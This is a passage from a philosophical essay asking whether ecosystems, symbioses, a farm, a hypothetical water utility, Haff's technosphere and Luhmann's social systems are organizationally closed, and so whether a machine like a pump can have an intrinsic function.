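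## Ecosystems, symbioses and farms as closed systems of unlike parts

Several philosophers of biology think that an ecosystem can be organizationally closed and that its species have functions in it, even though organisms such as the grass, deer and fungi of a meadow don't form a single body or lineage. If they are right, the fact that the pumps, fitters and clerks of a waterworks don't form one either is no reason to doubt that the waterworks maintains itself.

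### The carbon loop

In 2014 Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani extended the organizational account from organisms to ecosystems. They define a living part of an ecosystem as having a function if it channels matter and energy in a specific way and belongs to a closed set of parts that do so. *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea with a simple ecosystem. Plants take carbon dioxide from the air and turn the carbon into leaves and fruit. Animals eat some of this and turn the carbon into flesh. Fungi and bacteria decompose dead plants and animals, which releases nutrients for new plants. The carbon atoms could have gone almost anywhere, but the plants, animals and decomposers restrict where they go, as a pipe does with water.

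They also keep one another going. Animals need plants to eat, decomposers need dead matter, and plants would run short of nutrients without decomposers.

The water cycle does not count as a closure of constraints, but an ecosystem that cycles carbon may, because its constraints are the populations the carbon passes through. A leaf becomes part of a caterpillar much as sea water becomes cloud, but a meadow's grass is still there after a given carbon atom has passed through it, whereas a cloud is nothing more than the water in it. It is debatable, though, whether the grass *directly* helps to produce a grazing animal, as Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure requires. Grass supplies a deer with material, but the deer's own body turns that material into teeth and a stomach.

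The main example in the 2014 proposal is the tank bromeliad and the organisms that live in it. Tank bromeliads are tropical plants related to the pineapple, and their overlapping leaves form wells that catch rain and debris. Spiders, flies and other small animals live there. Their droppings and carcasses collect in the wells, microbes break this waste down, and the plant absorbs nutrients from it through its leaves. The plant in turn gives the animals and microbes somewhere to live.

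*Nutrient cycling in bromeliad phyllosphere* describes an experiment in which researchers used antibiotics to reduce the bacteria on some bromeliads. Waste from resident animals supplied about 11% of the nitrogen in these plants, compared with 27% in plants that kept all their bacteria. The untreated plants also grew 13% more and accumulated 57% more soluble protein. Montévil and Mossio's definition calls for comparing a process with and without a supposed constraint, and here the bacteria make a difference to the plant. But the results cover only one direction of the loop, so they don't show how much the bacteria or the spiders depend on the bromeliad.

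### How often ecosystems are closed

Odenbaugh (2018), in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, objects that ecologists rarely provide evidence that an ecosystem is closed. They still talk about functions, so he prefers Cummins's causal-role theory, under which a species might have a function because it helps the ecosystem recycle nutrients. Odenbaugh (2019), in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology*, applies this approach to experiments on how biodiversity affects ecosystems.

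The two theories differ on whether lightning has an ecological function. Like some bacteria, lightning converts nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use. Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, notes that Odenbaugh attributes a function to lightning for this reason and regards such flexibility as a strength. Organizational theorists attribute a function to the bacteria but not to lightning, because nothing in the ecosystem produces or controls it.

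Odenbaugh's objection is a good one against anyone who assumes that ecosystems are closed, but it doesn't show that they aren't. His alternative also doesn't help with the pump in a waterworks, because the pump's causal role doesn't make its function intrinsic.

Christopher Lean argued in 2021 that closure is exceptional in nature and occurs mostly in small ecosystems, such as that of a bromeliad, where a few populations live close together. In larger ecosystems, he argued, species come and go too freely for closure. Defenders of the organizational theory reply that species can arrive in a place by chance and still come to depend on one another. They add that closure requires only some of an ecosystem's constraints to be mutually dependent, so we can look for closed groups within a larger, looser network.

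There is some evidence that such groups might exist. In 2007 Jens Olesen and colleagues analysed 51 networks of plants and the animals that visit their flowers, covering almost 10,000 species. In 29 of the networks, the species fell into distinct groups averaging 32 species each, and about 60% of the links were between species in the same group. However, a link means only that an animal visits a flower, not that either needs the other, so the groups are at best places to look for closure. *Can Constraint Closure Provide a Generalized Understanding of Community Dynamics in Ecosystems?* (Peck and Heiss, 2021) explores the idea with a simulation, which can't establish that a particular forest is closed.

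Clark raises a different problem by imagining two islands, one of which has three species that form a closed system. Animals of a fourth species sometimes arrive from the second island and help to maintain the system, but they would die out on the first island if no more came. The population on the second island therefore contributes to the system and gets nothing back. We seem to leave out something important if we say that this population has no function, but to give it one we have to extend the system to both islands. Even an animal that never leaves the second island then has a function in the first island's ecosystem.

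Odenbaugh's theory has a similar problem, because species all over the world *would* affect the first island if someone introduced them. Clark concludes that philosophers should stop judging theories by how neatly they separate functions from nonfunctions. A description of functions is good enough if it helps us understand the ecosystem. Where the ecosystem ends may depend on the research question.

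An organizational theorist could instead accept that the population on the second island has no function, just as oxygen has none in an animal. Clark's own solution would be a problem for anyone who wants to give the pump an intrinsic function, because an intrinsic function can't depend on an observer. If where a system ends depends on what researchers ask, neither bees nor pumps have intrinsic functions in any larger system.

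### Exchanging nutrients and sharing control

Partners that live in or on one another often depend on each other more closely than grass and deer do. A holobiont is a host together with its microbes, such as a person and their gut bacteria. Bich (2019) argues in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems* that closure is different from self-sufficiency, so holobionts don't undermine the idea of closure even though the host needs its microbes to maintain itself.

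His simplest example of a closed system that needs outside help is a hypothetical step towards life, in which a catalyst A helps to produce a catalyst B, and B helps to produce A. This mutual production makes them closed in a basic way. They would drift apart in open water, so they need tiny pores in a rock to keep them together. The pores are still not part of the system, because A and B don't influence how the pores form.

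When another organism provides what is missing, Bich looks at how the partners affect each other. Some hosts and microbes only exchange nutrients. Each supplies raw materials for processes that the other controls, and Bich sees no reason to redraw the boundary of either. In other partnerships, each organism controls some of what happens inside the other. Certain soil fungi live in plant roots, where they receive carbon and supply nitrogen and phosphate. The exchange happens across a contact surface within the root cells, and both the fungus and the plant regulate how that surface develops. Similarly, bacteria in a biofilm can respond to a food shortage by passing one another enzymes that control reactions in the receiving cells.

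Bich uses the term "cross-control" for cases where partners control each other's internal processes. He thinks cross-control integrates them into a larger functional system, which may have a closure of its own, although each partner also remains a closed system. A holobiont should therefore count as one integrated system only if the host and its microbes control each other in this way, which biologists have to establish case by case. The Hawaiian bobtail squid is a good candidate. Its luminous bacteria trigger changes in the organ that houses them, and the squid limits their numbers by expelling most of them every morning.

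Bich also describes a parasite, *Cymothoa exigua*, that enters a fish and cuts the blood vessels of its tongue. The tongue falls off, and the parasite attaches to the stump and serves as a new tongue. The fish keeps the parasite alive but did not produce it. Similarly, a waterworks can maintain a pump that an outside manufacturer made.

Bich puts ecosystems in a separate category because their members mostly control the external conditions in which others live. This helps with the difficulty about grass and deer. The meadow may still be closed, but it is less tightly integrated than a plant and its root fungi.

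We could also describe these partnerships without any larger system. *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* (Holt 2020), a doctoral thesis, argues that organisms in a symbiosis often serve ends outside themselves, so their functions are partly extrinsic, though in a fundamentally different way from an artifact's. On this view, a bee that carries pollen would have a function for the apple tree whether or not the two belonged to one self-maintaining whole. If Holt is right, machines are not the only things with extrinsic functions. But we still need the larger system to give the pump an intrinsic function.

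### An apple orchard and its laws

Nunes-Neto and colleagues go on to include people. Their example is apple growing in Chapada Diamantina, a region of the Brazilian state of Bahia where farmland and a large national park form one production system. Wild bees feed at the apple blossom and pollinate it. Without pollination there would be no fruit, and fallen fruit feeds the organisms in the soil. These organisms make the soil fertile, which allows the trees to grow. The trees, bees and soil organisms therefore form a loop like the one in the simple ecosystem, and Nunes-Neto and colleagues place it within a system of four levels:

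1. the flow of matter, such as the carbon in the apples;
2. the trees, bees and soil organisms that channel this flow;
3. the farmers, along with the people who transport the apples, eat them and deal with the waste;
4. the laws, public funding, education and values that influence how all these people behave.

The higher levels regulate the lower ones. A farmer acts on the trees, for example, and a public bank affects the farmer by lending money for one kind of agriculture rather than another.

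Nunes-Neto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of norm in this system. Natural norms concern what the bees, trees and soil organisms must do for the ecosystem to maintain itself. Social norms come from people and concern either nature, as when a farmer who needs a certain harvest expects the bees to pollinate at a certain rate, or people's own conduct, as with a law on farming. The same farmer may plant trees and campaign to change the law, so Nunes-Neto and colleagues prefer to classify the norms rather than the people.

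Natural and social norms can conflict. Domesticated apple trees cannot reproduce without growers, so some human control is unavoidable. But farming methods and agricultural policies are harming the wild bees the harvest depends on. Nunes-Neto and colleagues think social norms should adjust the natural ones without violating them, since otherwise the whole system may collapse. They leave open how to achieve this.

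They are sceptical that technology alone could solve the problem, and give robot bees as an example. A robot that carried pollen would do a bee's work, but bees live partly on the orchard's nectar and pollen, whereas the orchard would not sustain the robot. That would change if the farmers used their apple income to have the robots built and repaired. The robot would then be in much the same position as the pump in a waterworks.

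The orchard is the closest, though incomplete, precedent for a closed system that includes institutions. Nunes-Neto and colleagues trace step by step how trees, bees and soil organisms depend on one another, although one link is rather weak because soil organisms also live on dead leaves. They trace the human levels in less detail. Farmers who live off their apples depend on the orchard, but it is much less clear that a law or a public bank does, since both would probably survive if the orchard failed. Nunes-Neto and colleagues say only that closure can "at least in principle" be applied to such systems.

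### A water utility

Unlike a bee, a pump isn't alive, but defenders of the ecological theory now allow nonliving things to have functions if the ecosystem controls them. For example, some Eurasian pines shed their dead lower branches, which keeps forest fires close to the ground. These fires probably kill young spruces, which would otherwise carry the flames to the treetops. The pines therefore influence the fires, which help preserve the pine forest. On this view, fire has a function there, but it would have none in a forest that didn't influence it.

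To apply the same reasoning to a machine, suppose a town's water utility relies on a pump, a repair crew, a parts factory, a training college, and a billing office that also administers the utility's rules. We also need to include the town's households, because they use the pumped water and pay for it.

| Part | What it channels | What it directly depends on | What it directly helps to maintain |
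|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | River water into the mains | Repair crew, parts factory | Households |
| Households | Some of their income into water bills | Pump | Billing office and rules |
| Billing office and rules | Payments into wages, fees and orders | Households | Repair crew, parts factory, training college |
| Training college | Recruits' practice into skill | Billing office and rules | Repair crew |
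| Parts factory | Metal into casings and impellers | Billing office and rules | Pump |
| Repair crew | Labour and spare parts into repairs | Billing office and rules, training college | Pump |

Each part can be a constraint because it outlasts the process it channels. The pump is practically the same after a litre of water has gone through it, and so is the college after a class has graduated. The set is closed because each part depends directly on at least one other part and helps to maintain at least one other. It also meets Montévil and Mossio's stricter requirement that it can't be split into two sets that are each closed, since every loop in the table passes through the pump, the households and the billing office.

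The pump also meets the three conditions for having a function. It contributes to the system by supplying water to the households whose payments keep the utility running. The system produces the pump, since the factory builds it and the crew maintains it. The system is also differentiated, because the pump, trained fitters and spare parts it produces help maintain it in different ways. If the dependencies in the table are real, pumping water is an intrinsic function of the pump. A pump that no longer delivers enough water then fails by the standard of what the utility needs to survive, as well as by its designer's standards.

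The utility can have regulation as well as repair. Its rules might require the crew to replace a bearing whenever the pump vibrates too much, just as a bacterium starts making tryptophan when supplies run low. In this respect the crew and the pump are more like the partners in a symbiosis than like grass and deer, because the crew controls what happens inside the pump, although the pump doesn't control what happens inside the crew's bodies.

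This does not give a function to everything connected with the utility. The river is indispensable, but the utility doesn't produce or maintain it, so it has no function in the utility. If the crew also looked after a pump that runs an ornamental fountain, the utility would maintain the pump, but the pump would do nothing to maintain the utility, so its function would be only extrinsic. On Odenbaugh's approach, both the river and the fountain pump could have functions, depending on which capacity of the town we wanted to explain.

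If the utility buys its pumps from a distant manufacturer that would be barely affected by losing the order, the factory is not part of the system. The other parts in the table still form a closed system, because the pump still depends on the crew. A bought pump does not fully meet the original condition of production, but when Saborido, Mossio and Moreno restated that condition in 2011, they required only that the system maintain the part. On that version, we don't have to include the manufacturer and all its suppliers, because a supplier belongs to the system only if it also depends on the system.

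Odenbaugh's demand for evidence applies to utilities as much as to ecosystems. The dependencies in the table are stipulated, and someone studying a real utility would have to establish them. The accounts would show who pays whom, but a payment doesn't prove dependence, just as an insect's visit to a flower doesn't. Better evidence would be what happened to the pump during a long strike by the repair crew, or to the crew when households stopped paying their bills.

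The link between the households and the billing office is the most doubtful. Montévil and Mossio's examples are physical and chemical processes, such as the transport of oxygen, and paying a bill may not be a process of the same kind. The link can also be missing. Suppose a neighbouring town has the same model of pump, but the national government pays all the utility's costs and the water is free. The households there need the pump, but they don't maintain anything that maintains it. Unless we extend the system to include the government and its taxpayers, that pump has no intrinsic function, even though it does the same work.

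## The technosphere as a self-maintaining Earth system

If a national government pays for a town's pumps, we can include the government and its taxpayers in the system, but they depend on further suppliers. If we keep adding suppliers, the system grows to include most of the industrial world. Since about 2012, Peter Haff, a geologist and civil engineer at Duke University, has argued that all the world's technology, together with the people and institutions that run it, forms a single system called the technosphere. (Kevin Kelly's "technium" is a related idea.) Everyone who builds or repairs a pump is inside this system. If the technosphere maintains itself, the boundary premise of Nicholson's argument fails for almost every machine on Earth.

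### A sphere with people in it

*Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. It contains most people, along with farm animals, crops, agricultural soil, phones, schools, armies, government bureaucracies, legal treatises and works of art. The name follows the geologists' practice of dividing the Earth into spheres of air, water, rock and living matter. In an interview, Haff and the German media theorist Erich Hörl discuss why Haff did not call it the "anthroposphere". Haff wanted to avoid the "Anthropocene illusion", a phrase he takes from Hörl and uses for people's tendency to put themselves at the centre of things.

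Haff calls the technosphere undesigned because nobody planned it as a whole. Engineers designed each dam and phone, but the worldwide network grew piecemeal, through feedback that few people understood. He compares this growth to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

Haff also calls the technosphere autonomous, meaning that it is largely beyond human control. He draws on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who held that a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system has ways of going wrong. Haff thinks the technosphere can behave in more ways than anyone trying to control it knows about or could regulate. He tells Hörl that "the system runs itself", but also that it depends completely on people. Both can be true, just as nobody steers a crowd leaving a stadium even though everyone in it decides where to walk.

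People count as parts because they and the rest of the technosphere depend on each other. *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (Mendes, 2021) reports Haff's estimate that without the technosphere the human population would fall from several billion to about ten million, roughly its size in the Stone Age. If that is roughly right, most people alive could not survive without the technosphere, which their work maintains. Mutual dependence is therefore more plausible for the technosphere than for a single utility, whose workers could find other jobs.

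### The six rules

In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) gives six rules for how people and large systems constrain one another. Some of the examples below are his.

1. Inaccessibility: large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts. A national power grid affects a household only through smaller things, such as a socket or an electricity bill.
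2. Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. Governments rarely change a policy because someone complains. There are exceptions, such as saboteurs who black out part of a grid.
3. Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has a wider range of behaviour than the person has. A crew can control a navy ship because its designers made sure that a crew could. Nobody did this for the technosphere.
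4. Reciprocity: people can interact directly only with systems of about their own size. Someone can use a phone, but cannot handle a single transistor inside it or deal with the whole phone network.
5. Performance: most people must do some of the work that keeps the technosphere running. Students attend classes and pay fees, which helps to keep a university going.
6. Provision: the technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and do that work. A university offers its students an education and better prospects, and may expel those who refuse to take exams.

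Only the rules of performance and provision concern self-maintenance, and Haff describes them together as a feedback loop. In a waterworks, for example, fitters keep the pumps running, and their wages and drinking water keep them able and willing to work. This loop looks much like the organizational account's conditions of contribution and production.

Provision is much weaker than production, though. In *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, a 2018 blog post, Haff applies the rule to a shirt. A button helps hold the shirt together, while strong thread and a buttonhole of the right size keep the button in place. But a shirt doesn't make its buttons or sew them back on. Haff also tells a reader of another 2018 post, *4.1 What is a part?*, that a system in his sense need not assemble itself. The technosphere could therefore obey all six rules without being closed.

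The technosphere, unlike a shirt, contains the factories and repair crews that maintain it, which is better evidence for closure. A speaker in Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* points out that when part of a power grid fails, people and automatic equipment quickly restore it. Millions of people maintain infrastructure full time, and nearly everyone else helps pay for it.

Even so, not everything on Haff's list belongs to a closed system. The pump in an ornamental fountain, for example, is part of the technosphere even if nothing that maintains it depends on the fountain. A closed system of machines and people would probably be smaller than the technosphere, and we would have to find it by tracing dependencies. Haff's method doesn't determine its boundary. He tells another reader of his blog that the choice of a system's boundary is always subjective at some level. That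 subjectivity is a problem for finding intrinsic functions, though not for studying energy flows.

### Needs without wishes

Haff writes that policies are likely to fail if they ignore "the needs of technology". In his 2023 entry he adds a rule of agency, under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. He says this implies neither consciousness nor intention. A need of the technosphere, like a candle flame's need for oxygen, is a condition without which it would stop. Examples are a supply of energy and enough people fit to work.

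In his blog, he says that the technosphere acts "as if it were trying to survive", since otherwise it would not be here to discuss, and that it has no foresight or cognition. In the interview, he drops the "as if" and says that it does whatever is in its own best interests. His argument supports only the blog's more careful wording.

The rule of agency is also too broad to support the case for the pump. If every system has an intrinsic purpose, so do shirts and cars, and intrinsic purpose no longer distinguishes an elephant from an air conditioner. Organizational theorists use "intrinsic" for something that few systems achieve. The liberality objection therefore applies far more strongly to Haff's rule than to the organizational account.

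The technosphere's need for energy leads to what Haff calls the fundamental dilemma of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human influence. He argues that improving people's lives, and preparing for disasters such as pandemics and asteroid impacts, will take more and more energy. But no system can increase its energy use forever, and growth produces side effects, such as climate change and cyber weapons, faster and faster. People would eventually be unable to adapt quickly enough to keep doing their work, and the technosphere would lose its coherence.

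Haff doesn't think holding energy use steady would solve the problem, because people would still need energy-intensive innovations to cope with an unpredictable world. He suggests a short-run compromise with the technosphere, in which people support growth in total energy use but direct it towards medicine or removing carbon from the air. The word "compromise" must be figurative here, since the technosphere has no intentions.

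The weakest step is the claim that well-being requires ever more energy. Insulating a house makes it more comfortable and reduces its heating bill. Haff expects rebound effects, in which people respond to greater efficiency by using more, and world energy use has kept growing. But rebound need not cancel the whole saving. Britain uses considerably less energy than it did in 2005, though partly because it imports goods whose manufacture uses energy elsewhere.

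### Thirty trillion tonnes

In 2017 Zalasiewicz, Williams and colleagues, including Haff, estimated in *Scale and diversity of the physical technosphere* that the physical part of the technosphere has a mass of about 30 trillion tonnes. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they used satellite data on the area of developed land, from cities to railway tracks. To convert area to mass, they also needed rough figures for the depth of the material. Rubble and other artificial ground average 1.6 metres deep in London, for example, but perhaps a metre in suburbs. They left out mines and boreholes, which are difficult to measure.

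The technosphere's total mass is about 100,000 times that of all living people. Spread over the roughly 80 million square kilometres the technosphere covers, it averages nearly 400 kilograms per square metre. Zalasiewicz calls the estimate of the total "very approximate" in Science News Explores' *Meet our trashy 'technosphere'*.

In 2020 Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated human-made mass at about 1.1 trillion tonnes, a far smaller figure. They worked mainly from records of how much concrete, brick, metal and other material people had produced, and counted only solid objects still in use. By their estimate, human-made mass overtook the dry mass of all living things in about 2020, give or take six years, and had been doubling roughly every twenty years.

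The two estimates are compatible because they count different things. Zalasiewicz and colleagues include farm soil, landfill and sea floor scraped by trawlers, which Elhacham and colleagues leave out. Bron, a reader of Haff's blog, says he and Andy Jarvis took another approach, deriving a mass from the technosphere's flows of energy and matter. Their figure was also below 30 trillion tonnes. Haff guesses that they excluded things the technosphere uses but did not produce, such as the basic ingredients of soil. That would bring the measurement closer to the production condition.

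None of these figures is evidence of closure, because a system's mass does not show whether it maintains itself. A bacterium weighing about a trillionth of a gram is organizationally closed, but a landfill can weigh millions of tonnes without maintaining anything. Zalasiewicz and colleagues divide the technosphere into an active part and a residue of waste. If the residue grows, the technosphere gets heavier but no better at maintaining itself.

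### Recycling as a test

Haff argued in 2013 that because the Earth gains and loses almost no matter, any system that processes materials must eventually recycle its waste or rely on other systems to do it. Otherwise the waste will build up until it interferes with the system.

The technosphere recycles its materials poorly. People recycle a good deal of iron and aluminium, and some glass, paper, plastic and building rubble. Much of the rest accumulates in landfill, in the sea or, as carbon dioxide, in the air. Zalasiewicz and colleagues contrast this with the almost perfect recycling of the nonhuman biosphere. In 2025 the Dutch organization Circle Economy put the recycled share of the materials entering the world economy at 6.9%. This figure makes recycling look slightly worse than it is, because materials still in use, such as the bricks in a standing house, aren't yet available for recycling.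 Fuel, however, can't be recycled once it is burned.

The technosphere can recycle poorly and still be closed, if closure means closure of constraints. A closed system must renew the structures that channel its materials, and a utility does this when it replaces an old pump, even with one made from newly mined iron. Animals don't recycle their own waste either, but a cow can leave its dung to beetles and microbes and walk to fresh grass. The technosphere spans the planet, so it cannot move to new resources, and other systems are not clearing up its waste fast enough. Poor recycling is therefore evidence that the technosphere cannot maintain itself indefinitely, even if its parts maintain one another now.

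Haff suggests that the technosphere may recycle poorly because it is so new. In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) develop a similar idea by dividing a planet's history into four stages. In the first, an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet as a whole. In the second, a mature biosphere, life strongly affects the air, oceans and climate, and the resulting feedbacks may help keep the planet habitable. Earth took well over a billion years to reach this stage. In the third, an immature technosphere, a civilization changes the planet inadvertently and in ways that threaten its own survival. In the fourth, a mature technosphere, people would deliberately keep their activities within limits that both civilization and the biosphere can sustain.

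Frank and colleagues place today's Earth in the immature technosphere stage. In their view, industrial civilization lacks "operational closure" (much the same as Varela's organizational closure) because it is pushing the climate out of the range in which that civilization developed.

They illustrate the danger with a ratio from a model that Savitch and colleagues published in 2021:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

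Here S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P is the amount each person emits, N is the largest population the planet can support, B is the birth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the warming the civilization can tolerate. The numerator is the rate at which a population of the maximum size warms the planet. Since 1/B is roughly the time a population takes to grow, the denominator is the tolerable warming divided by that time. If γ is greater than 1, people cause more than the tolerable warming within that time, and the population then drops within a few generations. In one run starting from the conditions of 1850, the crisis begins in about 2800 and the population halves within three centuries. Those dates are not a forecast, but the model shows how a civilization could grow steadily while destroying the conditions it depends on.

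A system can damage the external conditions it relies on and still be closed in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because their definition doesn't require it to preserve them. Yeast in a vat of grape juice produces alcohol until the alcohol kills it, but each cell maintains itself until then. Frank and colleagues require more, and they widen the system again to do so, treating the mature technosphere as part of a larger whole that includes the biosphere.

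Frank and colleagues may be right that today's technosphere lacks regulation on a planetary scale, which Bich considers necessary for an organism. The best counterexample is the response to ozone depletion. Scientists found that CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. Frank and colleagues call this response only "nascent" because individual governments still made the decisions. It still poses a problem for Haff, who wants people to abandon the idea of controlling the technosphere. His rule of control is that a single human cannot control a system with a wider range of behaviour. Governments, scientists and manufacturers acting together have a much wider range than any one person, and it was wide enough to deal with CFCs.

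### Autonomy and responsibility

Hörl largely welcomes the word "autonomous". He recalls that German thinkers from the 1920s to the 1950s treated the autonomy of technology as a question of mastery and nihilism, but he sees it as a reason to rethink how agency is divided between people and things.

Others think the word conceals human choices. Bruce Clarke, a scholar of the Gaia hypothesis, makes this objection most directly in *Humanizing the Technosphere*, a 2019 paper on the website Gaian Systems. Haff describes a power grid that "bristles with protective capabilities", as if it were an animal defending itself, but Clarke argues that Haff never shows that the technosphere has the closure that real autonomy requires. Clarke concludes that we should return responsibility for its development to people. His complaint about closure is fair, since a shirt can satisfy Haff's rules. His conclusion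 about responsibility needs further argument, because people could be responsible for what they do inside a closed system, and a system that isn't closed might still be out of anyone's control.

Mendes objects that people created the problem of waste and depletion and only people can solve it. He also quotes a 2017 criticism by Jonathan Donges and colleagues that Haff's perspective appears incompatible with the humanistic view behind the United Nations' sustainable development goals. Haff writes, for example, that from the technosphere's point of view, people who are too ill to work are "broken parts". He replies to Donges and colleagues that a detached, physical description is useful because it shows which humane goals are achievable.

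Haff has a separate reason for leaving intentions out. He wants to question the assumption that people construct technological systems, and starting from what people want would presuppose it. When a reader suggested that people support technologies such as smartphones because these have become part of their identity, he answered that this might be true, but was only one way in which a more general necessity takes effect. Setting intentions aside is a reasonable way to begin an inquiry, but a theory that starts this way can't provide evidence that they make little difference.

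The water supply of Flint, Michigan, shows what such a description can miss. In April 2014, under a state-appointed emergency manager, the city began taking its water from the local river to save money. Officials did not require treatment to control corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. Residents complained for months with little effect, as we would expect from the rule of impotence. But calling the episode a failure of provision would leave out who chose the river, who decided against the treatment and who could have changed course. The city returned to its previous supplier in October 2015, after residents and outside researchers had documented the lead.

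Haff can accept all of this, since he tells Hörl that people may have authority locally. The technosphere as a whole can be beyond anyone's control even though particular people are responsible for many of the decisions made within it. He comes closer to obscuring this when he tells readers to accept that the technosphere must use more energy, because the world's energy use depends partly on which power stations governments license, which fuels they tax and what companies decide to build.

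## Society as a closed system of communication

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) argued that society is a closed system of communications that produce further communications. In the 1980s he took the term autopoiesis from Maturana and Varela and applied it to communication. He did not count people or machines as parts of society. Haff counts both as parts of the technosphere, but he doesn't show that the technosphere is closed.

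The most doubtful link in the imagined water utility is the households' payment of their bills. Luhmann thinks a payment can belong to a self-maintaining system, but that system does not contain the pump.

### Information, utterance and understanding

People often picture communication as sending a message from one mind to another. Luhmann rejects this picture, because nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind. In his theory, which Fenoglio (2026) summarizes in *Asymmetric Communication*, a communication combines three selections:

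1. Information: what someone conveys, out of everything they might have conveyed.
2. Utterance: how they convey it, such as the words and the tone.
3. Understanding: how a receiver interprets it, having distinguished what the other person conveyed from the act of conveying it.

The receiver completes the communication. A letter becomes a communication only when someone opens it and understands it, though this understanding need not match what the writer meant. *The Complexity of Self-reference* (Poli, 2010) notes that we can therefore never attribute a communication to one person alone. If the reader then rejects what the letter says, the rejection is part of the next communication.

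*Unlocking Luhmann*, a glossary of Luhmann's theory by Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, stresses that communications are events, which vanish as soon as they occur. Unlike a heart, which a body can keep in repair for decades, a communication cannot be repaired. A social system lasts only as long as each communication leads to another. Luhmann calls such a system operationally closed, meaning that its operations connect only to further operations of the same kind. He thinks minds are closed in the same way, because thoughts lead only to thoughts. When someone expresses a thought, the utterance enters the conversation, but the thought itself does not.

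### Paying a water bill

Suppose a household transfers £40 to the water utility. The information is the sum and the bill it is for, and the utterance is the transfer. Understanding occurs when the billing office treats the £40 as settling the bill rather than as a gift or a mistake. The household can no longer spend this money, but the utility can use it to pay a fitter, who can use it to pay the rent. For Luhmann, the economy consists of such payments. Each relies on earlier payments, which supplied the money, and makes later ones possible. Each also relies on the expectation that payments will continue, because nobody would accept money otherwise.

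A broken pump affects the economy only when someone orders a part, demands a refund or raises a price. Repairing the pump may give people a reason to pay, but only another payment can continue the chain of payments.

Law works similarly. If a burst water main floods a shop, the owner may sue, and the court will hear evidence about the water. But it decides only whether the utility acted legally or illegally, based on statutes and earlier rulings. A higher court can overturn the ruling, but an engineer who thinks it is absurd cannot. According to Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer #10*, Luhmann described law as combining "normative closure" with "cognitive openness". Only law determines what is lawful, though courts learn facts from outside the law.

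### People and machines in society's environment

On this theory, the fitter, the pump and the members of the household are all in society's environment. Luhmann still considers them important, since society would end if minds stopped taking part in communication. He uses the term structural coupling for a lasting relationship in which two systems depend on and disturb each other while each responds only with its own operations. Language couples minds to society in this way. Thoughts and remarks can prompt each other, but neither becomes part of the other's system. *From intelligence to autopoiesis* (Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher, 2025) describes technology as a coupling between society and the physical world.

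The loop from pump to households to billing office to repair crew therefore cannot be a closed system in Luhmann's sense, because pumping water is not a communication. The pump helps keep alive the people who communicate, which makes it a condition of society but not a part of it. Luhmann also gives no support to Nicholson's contrast between a machine and its maintainers, since in his theory the fitter and the pump are both outside society.

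Luhmann requires a closed system to have operations of a single kind, but it is not obvious why. Montévil and Mossio have no such requirement, and an organism's constraints range from enzymes to blood vessels. Luhmann's rule has the advantage of drawing a sharp boundary, since a payment belongs to the economy and a thought about money does not. But he accepts that a living body is closed, even though its work is chemical, electrical and mechanical. If all of that counts as the single operation of living, one could also say that a waterworks has the single operation of maintaining its parts. Luhmann would need a reason to accept the first description and reject the second.

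A payment is over once someone has made it, so it isn't a constraint. A series of payments is like the water cycle, in which each stage leads to the next without channelling anything. Closure of constraints would require something lasting, such as a tariff or a contract, that channels payments and that payments help to maintain. Luhmann thinks communication has lasting structures, including laws and expectations, so his theory might be translated in this way. But he used the term "autopoiesis" to say that one operation follows another, not to explain what causes this. An intrinsic function requires a causal contribution to the system, so even if society is operationally closed, it doesn't follow that anything in it has an intrinsic function.

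### The dispute over extending autopoiesis

The inventors of autopoiesis objected to Luhmann's use of the concept. Becerra and Giordano (2019), in *Sistemas, sociología y constructivismo en el debate entre Maturana y Luhmann*, attribute two objections to Maturana. He distinguished cells, multicellular organisms, and groups of organisms that adjust to one another's behaviour, such as wolf packs. These groups are social, but Maturana denied that they are autopoietic. A pack does not produce its wolves the way a cell produces its proteins. It may last a long time, but only because each wolf keeps itself alive.

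Maturana's second objection is that a theory without individuals cannot explain social life, which he thought consists in how individuals coordinate their actions. In a 1980 article that Whitaker quotes, he wrote that "the individual is the center and motor of social phenomena". He also thought that social relations in the proper sense depend on love, by which he meant accepting another person as having a legitimate place beside oneself.

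Luhmann can answer the objection about production because he does not claim that society produces people. But his answer depends on excluding people from society, which Maturana also objects to.

Varela took a more moderate position, and in 1979 he separated autopoiesis from autonomy. An autonomous system is organizationally closed, because its components interact in ways that keep regenerating the same network of interactions. An autopoietic system must also produce its own components, which gives it a physical boundary such as a cell membrane. Varela found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as producing components, but he allowed that a social system might be autonomous. A waterworks could perhaps qualify as autonomous if repairs, wages and bills keep one another going. But autonomy alone would not give its pump an intrinsic function, because the organizational account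 also requires the system to produce or at least maintain the pump.

People also differ from cells in that a cell belongs to one body, while a person belongs to several social systems at once. The sociologist Peter Hejl made this point in the 1980s when he denied that social systems maintain themselves. A fitter, for example, may also be a parent, a voter and a member of a choir.

Mingers (1995), in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, explains why the extension is tempting. Organizations keep their identity while their members and structures change, as living things do, and the cybernetician Stafford Beer had already declared firms, hospitals and whole countries autopoietic. Mingers tested the idea against six criteria that Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe had published in 1974:

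1. The system has an identifiable boundary.
2. We can distinguish its components.
3. The components' properties determine how they interact.
4. The parts of the boundary form it through their relations with neighbouring parts.
5. The system's components produce the parts of the boundary.
6. They also produce the other components, except for any that the system permanently needs in order to produce the rest.

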